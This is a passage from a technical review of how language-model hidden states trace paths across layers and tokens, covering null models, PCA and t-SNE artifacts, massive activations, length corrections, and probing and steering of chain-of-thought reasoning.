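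Each of these angles is measured along a path from token to token, and only the comparison is made across layers. Later work sometimes confuses the two axes. Gjølbye and colleagues list the result among studies of a single token's path through the layers, although they otherwise separate the axes carefully. The distinction matters because training affects paths differently on each axis. Sarfati and colleagues found nearly straight paths through the layers in an untrained model, whereas along the tokens it is the trained model's paths that become straighter.

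"Straighter" is also a relative term. A straight path would have an angle of zero between successive steps. If successive hidden states were unrelated random vectors of equal length, the angle would average about 120 degrees, because a step away from a random point tends to undo part of the step that led there. The sentences that Hosseini and Fedorenko plot have average angles of roughly 100 to 130 degrees, even at layer 20. At any angle above 90 degrees, repeating the last step gives a worse forecast than assuming no movement at all, so the model can't be predicting just by extending the path in a straight line. Layer paths bend much less by the same formula. Pandey and Singh (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, measured about 41 to 48 degrees for reasoning and analogy prompts in three small models, and 15 to 18 degrees for minor variations in wording.

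Hosseini and Fedorenko also had GPT-2 XL continue sentences from their first three tokens, and its continuations had straighter paths than the human ones. They see this as perhaps the most direct test of their hypothesis. But the model used greedy decoding, which tends to produce predictable and repetitive text. In their example, the model continues "He is a" with "very good player, he is a". The comparison can't distinguish a tendency toward straight paths from a tendency toward predictable words, and it doesn't cover sampled text.

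### What the follow-ups changed

In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) confirmed the basic result in Gemma-2-27B, a larger and newer model. Paths for natural text straightened most in layers 15 to 25, and shuffling the words greatly reduced the effect. The team then placed 36 words on a six-by-six grid and prompted the model with random walks between neighbouring words. As the walk grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens, the model learned which words were neighbours, and the model's paths for new walks became straighter.

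Question-and-answer prompts did not follow the pattern. After several examples such as "Q: Latvia" and "A: Riga", the path through the fixed formatting between question and answer became straighter, but the path through the answer did not. With riddles, the answer's path became less straight after eight examples. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that straightening occurs when a model continues a predictable sequence and is not a general sign that the model has worked something out. This is a much weaker claim than the idea that straightening is the mechanism behind prediction.

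Another follow-up, *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (King, Fedorenko and Hosseini, 2026), studied single tokens instead of whole sentences. It averaged the last three angles before each token and compared them with the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, a measure of its uncertainty. Sharper bends went with more uncertainty in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, but the correlation peaked at about 0.15, so the bends account for at most about 2% of the variation in entropy.

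The 2023 study had no causal test, and King and colleagues added two. In the first, they shifted single hidden states by a fifth of the distance to the next one. Shifts along the path's recent directions of movement changed curvature and entropy together, while shifts in unrelated directions showed no such link. In the second, they trained small GPT-2 models with a penalty for curved paths. These models became slightly more certain of their next token without getting worse at prediction, though the team checked this only on sentences whose curvature had changed as intended. Straightening the path seems to affect a model's confidence a little, but the results don't show that it makes the model more accurate.

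Barenholtz (2026), in *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs*, drew a straight line through GPT-2's hidden states for three words and measured how far the fourth word's state was from it. This distance was almost unrelated to how improbable the word was (a correlation of 0.044), yet people read words with a large distance slightly more slowly. The slowdown was about 0.8% for probable words far from the line, compared with 4% for improbable words near it. Barenholtz describes the structure in the path as strictly local, which fits poorly with the idea that hidden states move steadily in one direction over a sentence.

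Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *The human language processing system straightens natural speech* that brain responses to speech follow straighter paths in higher areas than in early auditory ones. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) is one of the few studies to measure paths along both the layers and the tokens on the same text. Both kinds of path briefly straighten at the last word of a sentence, and the largest jump from token to token comes just afterwards. The two axes can therefore agree, but each had to be measured separately to show this.

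### How to tell which axis a paper studies

Readers can tell whether a study follows the layers or the tokens by checking which index increases from one point to the next and what stays fixed, such as the layer, the token or the text. The word "trajectory" or "curvature" in a title isn't enough. Damirchi and colleagues even define one kind of curvature as the cosine of the angle, which is largest when the path is straight. The source of the tokens also matters. If a person wrote the text, or the model used greedy decoding, the study contains no sampling and can't show how random draws affect the path.

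| Study | What changes from point to point | What stays fixed | Where the tokens come from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sarfati and colleagues | layer | last token of a chunk | *Walden* |
| Fernando and Guitchounts | half-layer | last token of a passage | Wikipedia |
| Pandey and Singh | layer | average over a short prompt | prompts written for the study |
| Damirchi and colleagues | layer, then token | question and candidate answer | supplied answers |
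| Hosseini and Fedorenko | token | layer | human sentences, or greedy decoding |
| Gjølbye and colleagues | every tenth token | layer | the model's own reasoning, over repeated runs |

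## Null models: patterns that random or distorted paths produce on their own

A path through a high-dimensional space can look organised even when it is random, so researchers compare hidden-state paths with a null model, which is artificial data without the claimed structure. The simplest null models are random paths, whose directness and turning angles can be calculated without simulation.

### Random walks and independent points

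In a random walk, each point is the previous one plus a step in a random direction. If the $N$ steps $v_1, \dots, v_N$ all have length $s$, the squared distance from start to end is

$$\Big\|\sum_k v_k\Big\|^2 = \sum_k \|v_k\|^2 + 2\sum_{j<k} v_j \cdot v_k \approx N s^2.$$

In a random walk of $N$ steps of length $s$, successive steps turn by about 90 degrees because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. In 768 dimensions, the angle between two of them typically differs from 90 degrees by only about 2 degrees. The dot products between different steps therefore roughly cancel, so the walk ends about $s\sqrt N$ from its start, while the path is $sN$ long. Its directness, the distance from start to end divided by the path length, is about $1/\sqrt N$, or 0.10 after 100 steps and 0.032 after 1,000.

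The other basic null has no memory at all. Each point is a fixed mean plus its own random deviation, $h_k = \mu + e_k$, where the deviations all have length of about $r$. Any two points are then about $\sqrt2\, r$ apart, whether they are neighbours or the two ends of the path, so the directness is $1/N$. The turns average about 120 degrees, the figure given earlier for unrelated states, because successive steps share a point:

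$$\cos = \frac{(e_{k+1}-e_k)\cdot(e_{k+2}-e_{k+1})}{2r^2} \approx \frac{-\|e_{k+1}\|^2}{2r^2} = -\frac12.$$

A single formula connects the two cases. Let $x_t$ be the deviation from the mean at step $t$, and let a fraction $\alpha$ of it disappear at each step before new noise $\xi_t$ arrives:

$$x_t = (1-\alpha)\,x_{t-1} + \xi_t.$$

This is a discrete Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which is a random walk when $\alpha = 0$ and a series of independent points when $\alpha = 1$. Once the process is stationary, the cosine between successive steps is $-\alpha/2$, and the directness of a long path is about $1/(N\sqrt\alpha)$.

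| Path | Directness, 100 steps | Directness, 1,000 steps | Typical turn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | 1 | 1 | 0° |
| Random walk ($\alpha=0$) | 0.10 | 0.032 | 90° |
| $\alpha=0.1$ | 0.032 | 0.0032 | 93° |
| $\alpha=0.5$ | 0.014 | 0.0014 | 104° |
| Independent points ($\alpha=1$) | 0.010 | 0.0010 | 120° |

Given these numbers, the straightening that Hosseini and Fedorenko found may reflect only a higher correlation between neighbouring states. In this process, the average angle falls from 115 to 105 degrees when that correlation rises from about 0.15 to about 0.48, even though the path has no tendency to keep going in the same direction.

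The table also shows the size of the length effect that Gjølbye and colleagues correct for before they compare easy and hard problems.

### Why hidden states can't wander off

A random walk gets further from its start over time, but hidden states at a fixed layer can't do this indefinitely. Normalisation limits the size of each update, and every hidden state at that layer is built from the same number of updates, whether it belongs to token 10 or token 10,000. The maximum length of a hidden state therefore doesn't increase as the text grows.

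If all the points lie within a distance $R$ of some centre and the average step has length $s$, then

$$\text{directness} \le \frac{2R}{Ns}.$$

Over a long enough text, directness must therefore fall at least as fast as $1/N$, as it does for independent points. If a study reports only that its paths are "less direct than a random walk", the result may reflect only this limit. A random walk may still be a better comparison than independent points over a short stretch of text.

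*PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) describes how an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck path in many dimensions behaves when it starts at its mean. The path first moves away like a random walk, then wanders around a sphere at a nearly fixed distance from the mean. With $\alpha = 0.01$, it takes roughly 50 steps to reach the sphere, whose radius is about seven times the size of the random part of a step. A graph of distance from the start would rise and then level off, which could easily be mistaken for a text settling into an attractor.

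### Principal components and t-SNE

Nobody can look at 768 dimensions, so many studies plot paths in two. The most common method is principal component analysis, or PCA. It finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein proved that for a long random walk in a space with many more dimensions than steps, the position along component $k$ follows a cosine,

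$$\text{position}_k(t) \propto \frac1k\cos\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right), \qquad \text{share of variance} = \frac{6}{\pi^2k^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of steps. The first component takes about 61% of the variance and the second about 15%, so a flat plot of a completely random walk captures 76%.

This happens because random steps contain fast and slow fluctuations in equal measure, but the slow ones contribute more to their sum. The longer a fluctuation keeps its sign, the further it moves the walk. The amplitude falls as $1/k$, so the variance falls as $1/k^2$.

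The first two components form a parabola when plotted against each other, since $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$. On this plot, a random walk seems to move steadily from left to right and reverse its vertical direction exactly halfway. If the points were hidden states from a chain of thought, a reader could mistake the first half for exploration and the second for convergence. Other pairs of components give loops and figures of eight. These shapes don't depend on the details of the steps, as long as the steps have zero mean and spread over enough dimensions.

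A smooth arc rules out independent points. In simulations of 1,000 steps, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that the curves were almost unchanged at $\alpha = 0.0001$ and unrecognisable at $\alpha = 0.1$. The arc therefore shows that the states change slowly compared with the length of the path, but not that they follow a meaningful course. The direction of a steady drift would become the leading component, which could then account for well over 61% of the variance. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found roughly this pattern in the weights of an image classifier during training.

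Neuroscientists have run into the same problem. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss work by Shinn on "phantom oscillations", which PCA produces from signals that are merely smooth or shifted in time. They also point out that jPCA, a variant designed to find rotations, has found rotations that weren't there. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* works through the case of shifted signals. Suppose that coordinate $i$ responds to an event with a bump $z(t)$ of size $a_i$, but slightly early or late, by $\tau_i$. Then

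$$a_i\,z(t+\tau_i) \approx a_i\,z(t) + a_i\tau_i\,z'(t).$$

PCA can now find a second component that follows the slope of the bump. Plotting the bump against its slope gives a loop, so a single event can look like a cycle.

Another popular method, t-SNE, is even less suitable for measuring distances. Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced it in 2008 to show which points are neighbours. It turns distances into probabilities that two points are neighbours, using a narrower range in crowded regions and a wider one in sparse regions, and then looks for a flat arrangement with similar probabilities. For points that are far apart, the probability is practically zero whether the distance is 50 or 500, so the gap between two clusters on the plot does not measure the gap between them in the full space. The sizes of the clusters are not comparable either. The method can also break a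 continuous path into separate clusters.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) uses a t-SNE plot to illustrate that some attention keys lie closer to the queries than others. The attention scores are better evidence for this than distances on the plot, because the model computes the scores in the full space.

### Shared directions and oversized coordinates

Many studies compare hidden states by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Take the vectors $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$, which have a cosine of 0. If both gain an extra coordinate of 20, the cosine becomes

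$$\frac{20\cdot20 + 3\cdot0 + 0\cdot3}{\sqrt{20^2+3^2}\,\sqrt{20^2+3^2}} = \frac{400}{409} \approx 0.98.$$

Adding the same large value to one coordinate of two unrelated vectors makes their cosine similarity close to 1. The distance between them doesn't change, because the shared value cancels when one vector is subtracted from the other. A constant offset therefore distorts cosines between hidden states but doesn't affect step lengths, directness or turning angles.

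Anisotropy is the tendency of hidden states to point in similar directions. The usual measure is the average cosine between randomly paired states. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) also uses the length of the average vector divided by the average length of the vectors. Both measures are near 1 when one shared direction dominates.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced most of this effect to a handful of coordinates. They split the cosine into one contribution per coordinate,

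$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_i \frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

and averaged each contribution over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In the last layer of GPT-2, the average cosine was 0.885, and just three of the 768 coordinates supplied 97% of it. Without those three, the cosines changed so much that they accounted for only 23% of the variance in the original ones. Yet setting the dominant coordinates to zero hardly changed GPT-2's predictions. Cosine similarity was mostly measuring something that the model barely used.

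Anisotropy may not be entirely an artifact. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) argues that it may partly reflect the structure of syntax and how models learn it, in which case removing it could also remove real information. Measured anisotropy also depends on which vectors are compared. *Lost in State Space* (2026) examined a Mamba model, which updates a running memory instead of using attention. For ten sentences on unrelated topics, the average cosine was 0.9999 between the final memory states and 0.453 between averages of the model's outputs.

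### Massive activations and the first token

Some coordinates are oversized only at certain tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found values above 2,000 in LLaMA2-7B, where the median was 0.2. They occurred in just two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Setting four of these values to zero cut average accuracy on standard tests from 69% to 37%, but setting them to their usual values made no difference. The model therefore depends on these values, even though they carry almost no information about the particular text.

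These values distort a path much more than a constant offset does, because they appear at one token and are gone at the next. A path with 1,000 steps of length 25 between independent points has a directness of about 0.001. If one coordinate of the first point is 2,000, the first step and the distance from start to end both become about 2,000, and the directness rises to about 0.07. If the spike is in the middle of the path instead, it adds a long step out and a long step back, with a turn of nearly 180 degrees between them.

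The first token, whatever its meaning, usually also receives a large share of the attention from later tokens, and researchers call such a token an attention sink. Several papers from 2026 explain how the large values arise and how they relate to the sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that one or two early updates add the large values, later updates mostly preserve them, and updates near the end cancel them. In seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of vocabulary entries produced these large values when placed first. The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention update applies the same fixed linear map to it in every text. This map moves it towards a direction that an early MLP amplifies. Something similar can happen to full stops and line breaks because they attend mostly to themselves.

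In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) also traced the spikes to one layer, and showed that after it the affected hidden state points in nearly the same direction for every input. Attention sinks begin in the next layer. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced the trigger to a single coordinate of the MLP's input. In Llama-3.2-1B, this is coordinate 894. For the first token of one random sequence, its value was 8.8, while every other coordinate was below 2 in absolute value. When the team fed random vectors to the MLP, a massive activation appeared if the largest value was in coordinate 894, but not if it was in either of two other coordinates they tried. They also found that a simplification in Sun, Canziani and colleagues' account of the amplifier holds approximately in only one of the six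 models they checked.

Models don't need the spikes if their developers train them differently. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters from scratch and added a normalisation step after each update. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, while the attention sinks remained and prediction improved slightly. They conclude that spikes and sinks occur together because of design choices and don't depend on each other.

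How badly a path is affected depends on the model and the layer. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and an OLMo model. In models with large values, one or two directions account for 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers. But Sun, Canziani and colleagues found first-token spikes in Llama 3 8B for nearly every vocabulary entry. The two teams may have measured different tokens, since a spike at the first token wouldn't appear in measurements of later ones.

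Taking the path from the last layer avoids most of these spikes but not oversized coordinates. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that some last-layer coordinates are extreme for most inputs and that their function is to predict frequent words.

### Signals that grow with the token index

Some changes along a path may depend on the text's length rather than its content. GPT-2's position vectors can put the token index directly into its hidden states. Llama models apply position information to the queries and keys instead, but the context still grows with each token.

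Even a weak drift has a large effect on directness. Suppose independent points also shift in one fixed direction by 1% of a normal step at each token. After 1,000 steps, the random part contributes a directness of about 0.001, while the drift contributes about 0.01. The drift makes the path about ten times as direct, although its turns are still almost exactly 120 degrees. Two unrelated texts with this same drift would also seem to move in the same direction.

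*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) measured how hidden states change with position in two pretrained models. The states occupied steadily more dimensions along the text, and the correlation between earlier and later states also depended on position. Neither happened in a stationary surrogate, artificial data whose statistics are the same at every position. The previous 500 states could account for up to 80% of the variance in the next one. The paper plots a baseline alongside this figure because any 500 directions in a 4,096-dimensional space capture about 12% of a random vector's variance.

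Formatting can cause a similar confusion. If failed solutions contain more line breaks, and line breaks have unusual hidden states, the paths of failed solutions will differ in shape for that reason alone. Researchers can reduce both problems by subtracting the average state at each token index and comparing only tokens of the same kind, such as the full stops at the ends of sentences.

### Corrections and surrogate data

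The simplest correction is centring, which subtracts the average vector from every state. This removes the shared offset from cosines but doesn't change the steps of a path. It also fails when a coordinate varies widely from token to token. Timkey and van Schijndel tested corrections by checking how well cosines between words matched human similarity ratings. Centring helped in most models but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where a few coordinates had very high variance.

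Standardising, which also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation so that all coordinates count equally, worked best in their tests. But spikes can spoil this correction. Suppose a coordinate is 2,000 at one token in a thousand and otherwise varies with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its overall standard deviation is then about 63, so standardising shrinks its ordinary variation to almost nothing. The first token and other spike tokens should therefore be left out before the standard deviations are computed.

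Another option is to remove the oversized coordinates or the leading principal components. Timkey and van Schijndel subtracted the average and removed the top seven components, which generally helped but did little for the final layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Removal is riskier when the leading component is the slow drift that a study is meant to measure. Reporting results with and without these directions shows whether the finding depends on them.

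Surrogate data can test whether the order of the points matters. Shuffling the hidden states gives a path with turns of about 120 degrees if no spikes remain. This null is easy to reject, because any similarity between neighbouring tokens is enough. A random path with the same correlation between neighbours, such as the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process above, is a fairer test of whether the real path has a direction.

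A more complete stationary surrogate keeps the correlations at all distances. One common method splits each coordinate's values along the text into waves of different frequencies, shifts each wave by a random amount that is the same for all coordinates, and adds the waves back together. This preserves how quickly each coordinate changes and how the coordinates vary together, but destroys any particular sequence of events. It also spreads a single spike across the whole text, so a spike alone can make the real path differ from its surrogate.

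A loop or turning point found on a two-dimensional plot should also be tested in the full 768-dimensional space. If a path really returns to an earlier position, the distance between the two hidden states will be small in that space, and smaller than the usual distance between surrogate states the same number of steps apart.

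## Measurements of path shape during chain-of-thought reasoning

Let $h_0, h_1, \dots, h_T$ be the hidden states that a researcher samples at one layer while a model writes out its reasoning. The path's length $L$, net displacement $\Delta$ and directness $D$ are then

$$L=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|h_t-h_{t-1}\|,\qquad \Delta=\|h_T-h_0\|,\qquad D=\frac{\Delta}{L}.$$

Menger curvature measures how sharply the path bends at three successive points $A$, $B$ and $C$. It is one divided by the radius $R$ of the circle that passes through them:

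$$\kappa=\frac1R=\frac{4\times\text{area of triangle }ABC}{|AB|\,|BC|\,|AC|}.$$

Suppose a path goes from (0, 0) to (3, 0) and then to (3, 4). Its length is 7 and its displacement is 5, so its directness is 5/7, or about 0.71. The three points form a triangle with an area of 6, so the Menger curvature is 4 × 6 / (3 × 4 × 5), or 0.4. Doubling the coordinates leaves the directness unchanged but halves the curvature, so curvature is hard to compare between models whose hidden states differ in scale. Menger curvature also does not detect a reversal along a straight line. A path from (0, 0) to (3, 0) and back to (1, 0) has a curvature of zero because its points lie on one line, although its directness is only 0.2.

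If both steps have length $s$ and the path turns by an angle $\theta$, the formula simplifies to $\kappa = 2\sin(\theta/2)/s$. The curvature rises only from $1.41/s$ for the 90-degree turns of a random walk to $1.73/s$ for the 120-degree turns of independent points, whereas halving the step length doubles it. Menger curvature therefore mostly measures how short the steps are for paths with turns in this range.

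Token-by-token reasoning paths seem to fall in this range. Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, analysed more than 25,000 chains of thought in law, science, code and mathematics from Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The average cosine between successive steps was about −0.4 in every domain and at both model sizes, which corresponds to a turn of about 114 degrees. Anderson calls this a universal oscillation and suggests that attention and MLP updates push in opposite directions. A simpler explanation is that neighbouring states are only weakly related. An Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process with a correlation of 0.2 between neighbouring states gives a cosine of exactly −0.4.

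### Separating difficulty from length

Models usually write more on harder problems, and the extra length alone makes their paths less direct. Gjølbye and colleagues therefore asked whether a model's path changes shape on harder problems after controlling for length. They paired six reasoning models with instruction-tuned models that lack the extra training in long reasoning. For example, they paired R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek trained to imitate the reasoning of its larger R1 model, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Two of the reasoning models were paired with the same instruction-tuned model.

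Each model attempted 500 competitive programming problems, 500 mathematics problems and 500 satisfiability puzzles, which involve deciding whether a set of conditions can all hold at once. It made five attempts at each problem, with random sampling. The team recorded the hidden state at every tenth token in five evenly spaced layers, and stopped where the final answer began.

To put difficulty on a continuous scale, the team used the results of 32 models, including closed ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. They fitted a Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, in which the chance that model $j$ solves problem $i$ is

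$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-b_i)}},$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability and $b_i$ is the problem's difficulty. A model succeeds half the time when the two are equal. The fitted difficulties agreed only moderately with existing labels such as Codeforces ratings, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.56.

The length correction then has four steps, which the team carried out separately for each model and layer:

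1. Average the directness and the number of tokens $N$ over the five attempts at each problem.
2. Fit a straight line that predicts directness from $\log N$.
3. Subtract the prediction from the measured directness. If the line predicts 0.010 for answers of a certain length and the measured value is 0.012, the remainder is +0.002, so the path is more direct than usual for its length.
4. Compute the rank correlation between these remainders and the problems' difficulties.

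Before the correction, the median correlation for reasoning models on programming problems was −0.73, so harder problems tended strongly to have less direct paths. Afterwards it was +0.41.

| Median correlation of difficulty with corrected directness | Reasoning models | Baselines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

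Models with reasoning training clearly differ from those without it only in programming. In mathematics, almost no link remains between difficulty and directness, and in satisfiability the link is about the same for both kinds of model. The programming result was similar at all five layers and much stronger among correct solutions (+0.40) than among incorrect ones (+0.10).

### The choice of curve

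The correction assumes that directness falls in a straight line as $\log N$ grows. But in long paths it should fall roughly as $1/N$, as in any bounded path. A straight line fits that curve badly, as three made-up paths with a directness of exactly $1/N$ show:

| Steps | Directness | Prediction of the fitted line | Remainder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.00865 | +0.00135 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.00370 | −0.00270 |
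| 10,000 | 0.0001 | −0.00125 | +0.00135 |

The longest path looks more direct than expected only because the line predicts an impossible negative value. If the hardest problems have the longest answers, some of the positive correlation could come from this misfit. A line relating $\log D$ to $\log N$ would leave no remainder for any of the three paths.

Gjølbye and colleagues tried that version and two others, and checked how well each agreed with the original correction across models. Replacing $\log N$ with $N^{-1/2}$ gave nearly the same ranking (a rank correlation of 0.96). The log-log version showed almost no correlation with the original (−0.003), and the correlation was negative (−0.62) when they compared only problems with answers of similar length. On programming problems, reasoning models scored above their baselines under all four corrections, so that gap is more trustworthy than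 the figure of +0.41. They also found that the remainders no longer rose or fell with length overall, but this check can miss a U-shaped pattern like the one in the table.

They describe a second measure, the standard deviation of Menger curvature along the path, as more stable. In reasoning models, this measure was lower for harder programming problems after the log correction, with a median correlation of about −0.5, but the median was only −0.02 among problems with answers of similar length. Because curvature depends heavily on step length, the original correlation may come from steadier step sizes rather than steadier turns.

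### What "more direct" goes with

A more direct path can accompany a less straightforward argument. Gjølbye and colleagues had three small language models label each sentence of the reasoning on programming problems, without access to the hidden states. In the four models trained on R1's reasoning, frequent changes of strategy and expressions of doubt were associated with more direct paths for a given length. Statistically, each behaviour accounted for at least 71% of the link between difficulty and length-corrected directness. A careful reader could therefore get much of the same information from the text. The pattern was weaker in the reasoning model QwQ-32B, and in Phi-4-Reasoning directness correlated mainly with checking results.

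In programming, difficulty and directness were also about as strongly linked in the first 10% of the reasoning as over the whole of it. This fits poorly with the idea that the path gradually straightens as the model approaches a solution. Hard and easy programming problems may instead require different kinds of text from the start.

The team then tested whether the models' information about difficulty causes the effect. Linear probes could predict difficulty from the reasoning models' hidden states during programming problems, with an R squared of 0.22 to 0.37. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the team removed the probe's direction from the recorded states and recomputed the corrected correlation, which stayed at 0.4829. They then removed more directions until a probe could barely predict difficulty, and the correlation was still 0.4828. This is fairly weak evidence against a causal role, because they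 removed only three of 3,584 directions, which can hardly change a path's length or displacement.

In a more demanding test, the team changed the hidden states while the model was reasoning. They added the difficulty direction at nine strengths, from −3 to +3 standard deviations, and compared the effect with that of a random direction and a perpendicular one. Neither the corrected correlation nor the length of the reasoning changed systematically. However, adding the same vector to every hidden state doesn't change the steps between them, so the path's shape at that layer could change only if the model wrote different words. The measurements were also noisy. The three conditions were identical at strength zero but gave correlations of 0.53, 0.37 and 0.32. The experiment doesn't support the idea that the difficulty direction controls the path, but it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

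### Paths from one written step to the next

In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) sampled far fewer points. They gave school-level word problems from the GSM8K collection to three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the pretrained Base model, the instruction-tuned Instruct model and R1-Distill, a reasoning model. They told the models to begin each step with "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on, and recorded the hidden state of the token just before each marker and just before the marker for the final answer. All three models used greedy decoding.

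For each step number, the team trained linear probes to tell that step's hidden states from all the others. The Step 1 probes were over 99% accurate at every layer. For Step 5, accuracy was between 58% and 77% at the first layer, depending on the version, and passed 90% only after layer 6. The Step 1 result is unsurprising, because the state just before "Step 1" normally belongs to the end of the prompt, which is worded the same way for every problem.

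The probes also worked on versions of the model they had not been trained on, mostly with over 90% accuracy at the best layer. Some shared structure is expected, since Instruct and R1-Distill both started from the weights of Base. Without retraining, the probes reached at least 85% accuracy on harder mathematics problems and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. When the prompt didn't ask for numbered steps, the Instruct model still used "Step" markers in 64.5% of its answers and otherwise wrote paragraphs, lists or single blocks. The probes' best-layer accuracy on these free-format answers was 83% to 93%.

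These accuracies are less impressive than they look. The Instruct model writes 4.5 steps on average, so a probe that always predicted "not Step 2" would be right about 80% of the time if the test data kept the natural proportions. Sun and colleagues compare their results with the 59% accuracy of probes trained on shuffled labels. But they weighted rare and common classes equally in training, which makes an uninformative probe predict "yes" too often and lowers that baseline. The scores of 83% to 84% for Steps 2, 3 and 4 on free-format answers are therefore weak evidence. AUROC would have been a clearer measure.

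Even strong separation need not reflect progress in the reasoning, because the model could simply be counting steps. Before it writes "Step 4", the model has to predict that 4 comes next, and it can do so by attending to the 3 in its context. Sun and colleagues argue that if the states encoded only that some marker was coming, they would all cluster together. That rules out a generic signal for "new step" but not a counter. The free-format answers without numbers are a better test, although a model could count paragraphs too.

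Token position is harder to rule out as an explanation. Later reasoning steps occur at later token positions, and hidden states change with position regardless of content. Sun and colleagues do not report a probe trained only on token position or a comparison of different steps at the same position.

Nearness to the end of the solution is less likely to explain the whole result, because probes transferred between the Instruct and Base models even though their solutions differ in length. Half of Instruct's solutions have four steps or fewer, while the median for Base is six, so Step 4 is often the last step in Instruct and a middle step in Base. For Step 4, however, transfer accuracy averaged over layers was only 81% in one direction and 87% in the other.

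Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, give an extreme example of task format being confused with reasoning. Their probe classified with 100% accuracy whether Qwen3-14B was about to answer a question meant to require deduction, induction or inference to the best explanation. However, each type of question came from a different dataset, so recognising the dataset was enough. Accuracy fell to chance when the team removed all linear traces of the dataset, the number of answer options and the response length. Because each dataset matched exactly one type of reasoning, removing the dataset information was bound to have this effect, so the test can't show that the hidden states lack information about reasoning. But even a perfect score is weak evidence that a probe detects a property if the format always changes with that property.

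### Right and wrong solutions

Sun and colleagues also measured the distances between successive points in the Instruct model's last layer:

| Average distance | Right solutions | Wrong solutions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From Step 1 to Step 2 | 170.1 | 169.8 |
| Between the last two steps | 79.9 | 75.7 |
| From the last step to the answer marker | 115.0 | 101.6 |

Hidden states move equally far in right and wrong solutions early on, but they move less in wrong solutions near the end. A classifier that used the change from Step 1 to Step 2 predicted whether the answer would be correct with an average AUROC of 0.63. With features from the end of the path, the AUROC averaged 0.83 and peaked at 0.87 in layer 29. Solution length explains only part of this. The number of steps alone gave 0.65, and the late features still reached 0.85 when the lengths of right and wrong solutions were balanced. These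 features also outperformed a classifier based on the next-token probabilities at step boundaries, which reached 0.77.

The late features include the state just before the answer marker, when the model has already written out the whole solution, so they give little early warning. It is also unclear whether the path matters at all, because that final state alone reached 0.859, averaged over three training runs, while the features that included the last movement reached 0.853. The study also can't separate a failing solution from a hard problem, since greedy decoding gives only one solution per problem. The classifier was sensitive to format, and its AUROC dropped to 0.60 on free-format answers to GSM8K problems.

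*Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues, 2026) reports a much stronger early signal, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.88 from the first 20% of the tokens, for three small Qwen models on 86 mathematics problems. But the 20% cut-off depends on the answer's length, which is unknown until the model has finished.

### How much steering helped

Sun and colleagues used their classifier to decide when to intervene, and most of its benefit came from leaving correct solutions alone. Inserting "Wait, let me double check" before every final answer lowered accuracy by 30.5 percentage points, but inserting it only in the 12% of solutions that the classifier flagged lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. The most successful insertion, an extra "Step" marker, raised accuracy by 0.9 points when used in flagged solutions only. It fixed 26 of the 90 flagged solutions that were wrong and spoiled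 14 that were right, a net gain of 12 on a test of 1,319 problems.

In another method, Sun and colleagues averaged the hidden states of correct solutions at each step to get an ideal path. Whenever a new solution strayed too far from this path, they pushed its hidden state part of the way back. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.0% on six-step problems and from 67.7% to 75.4% on seven-step problems, but barely changed on shorter ones. The percentages are consistent with groups of 171 and 65 problems, which would mean 13 and 5 more correct answers. The team reports no comparison with random pushes of the same size, so the gains may not depend on the ideal path.

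### The same logic in different words

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Reasoning*, tried to separate logic from subject matter. They had GPT-5 create 30 abstract arguments of 8 to 16 steps and rewrite each one for 20 topics in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. One argument begins with "A implies B" and "B implies C". In its weather version, moist air leads to thunderclouds, which lead to heavy rain. In its finance version, a firm with healthy earnings can pay its interest, and a firm that can pay its interest gets a loan.

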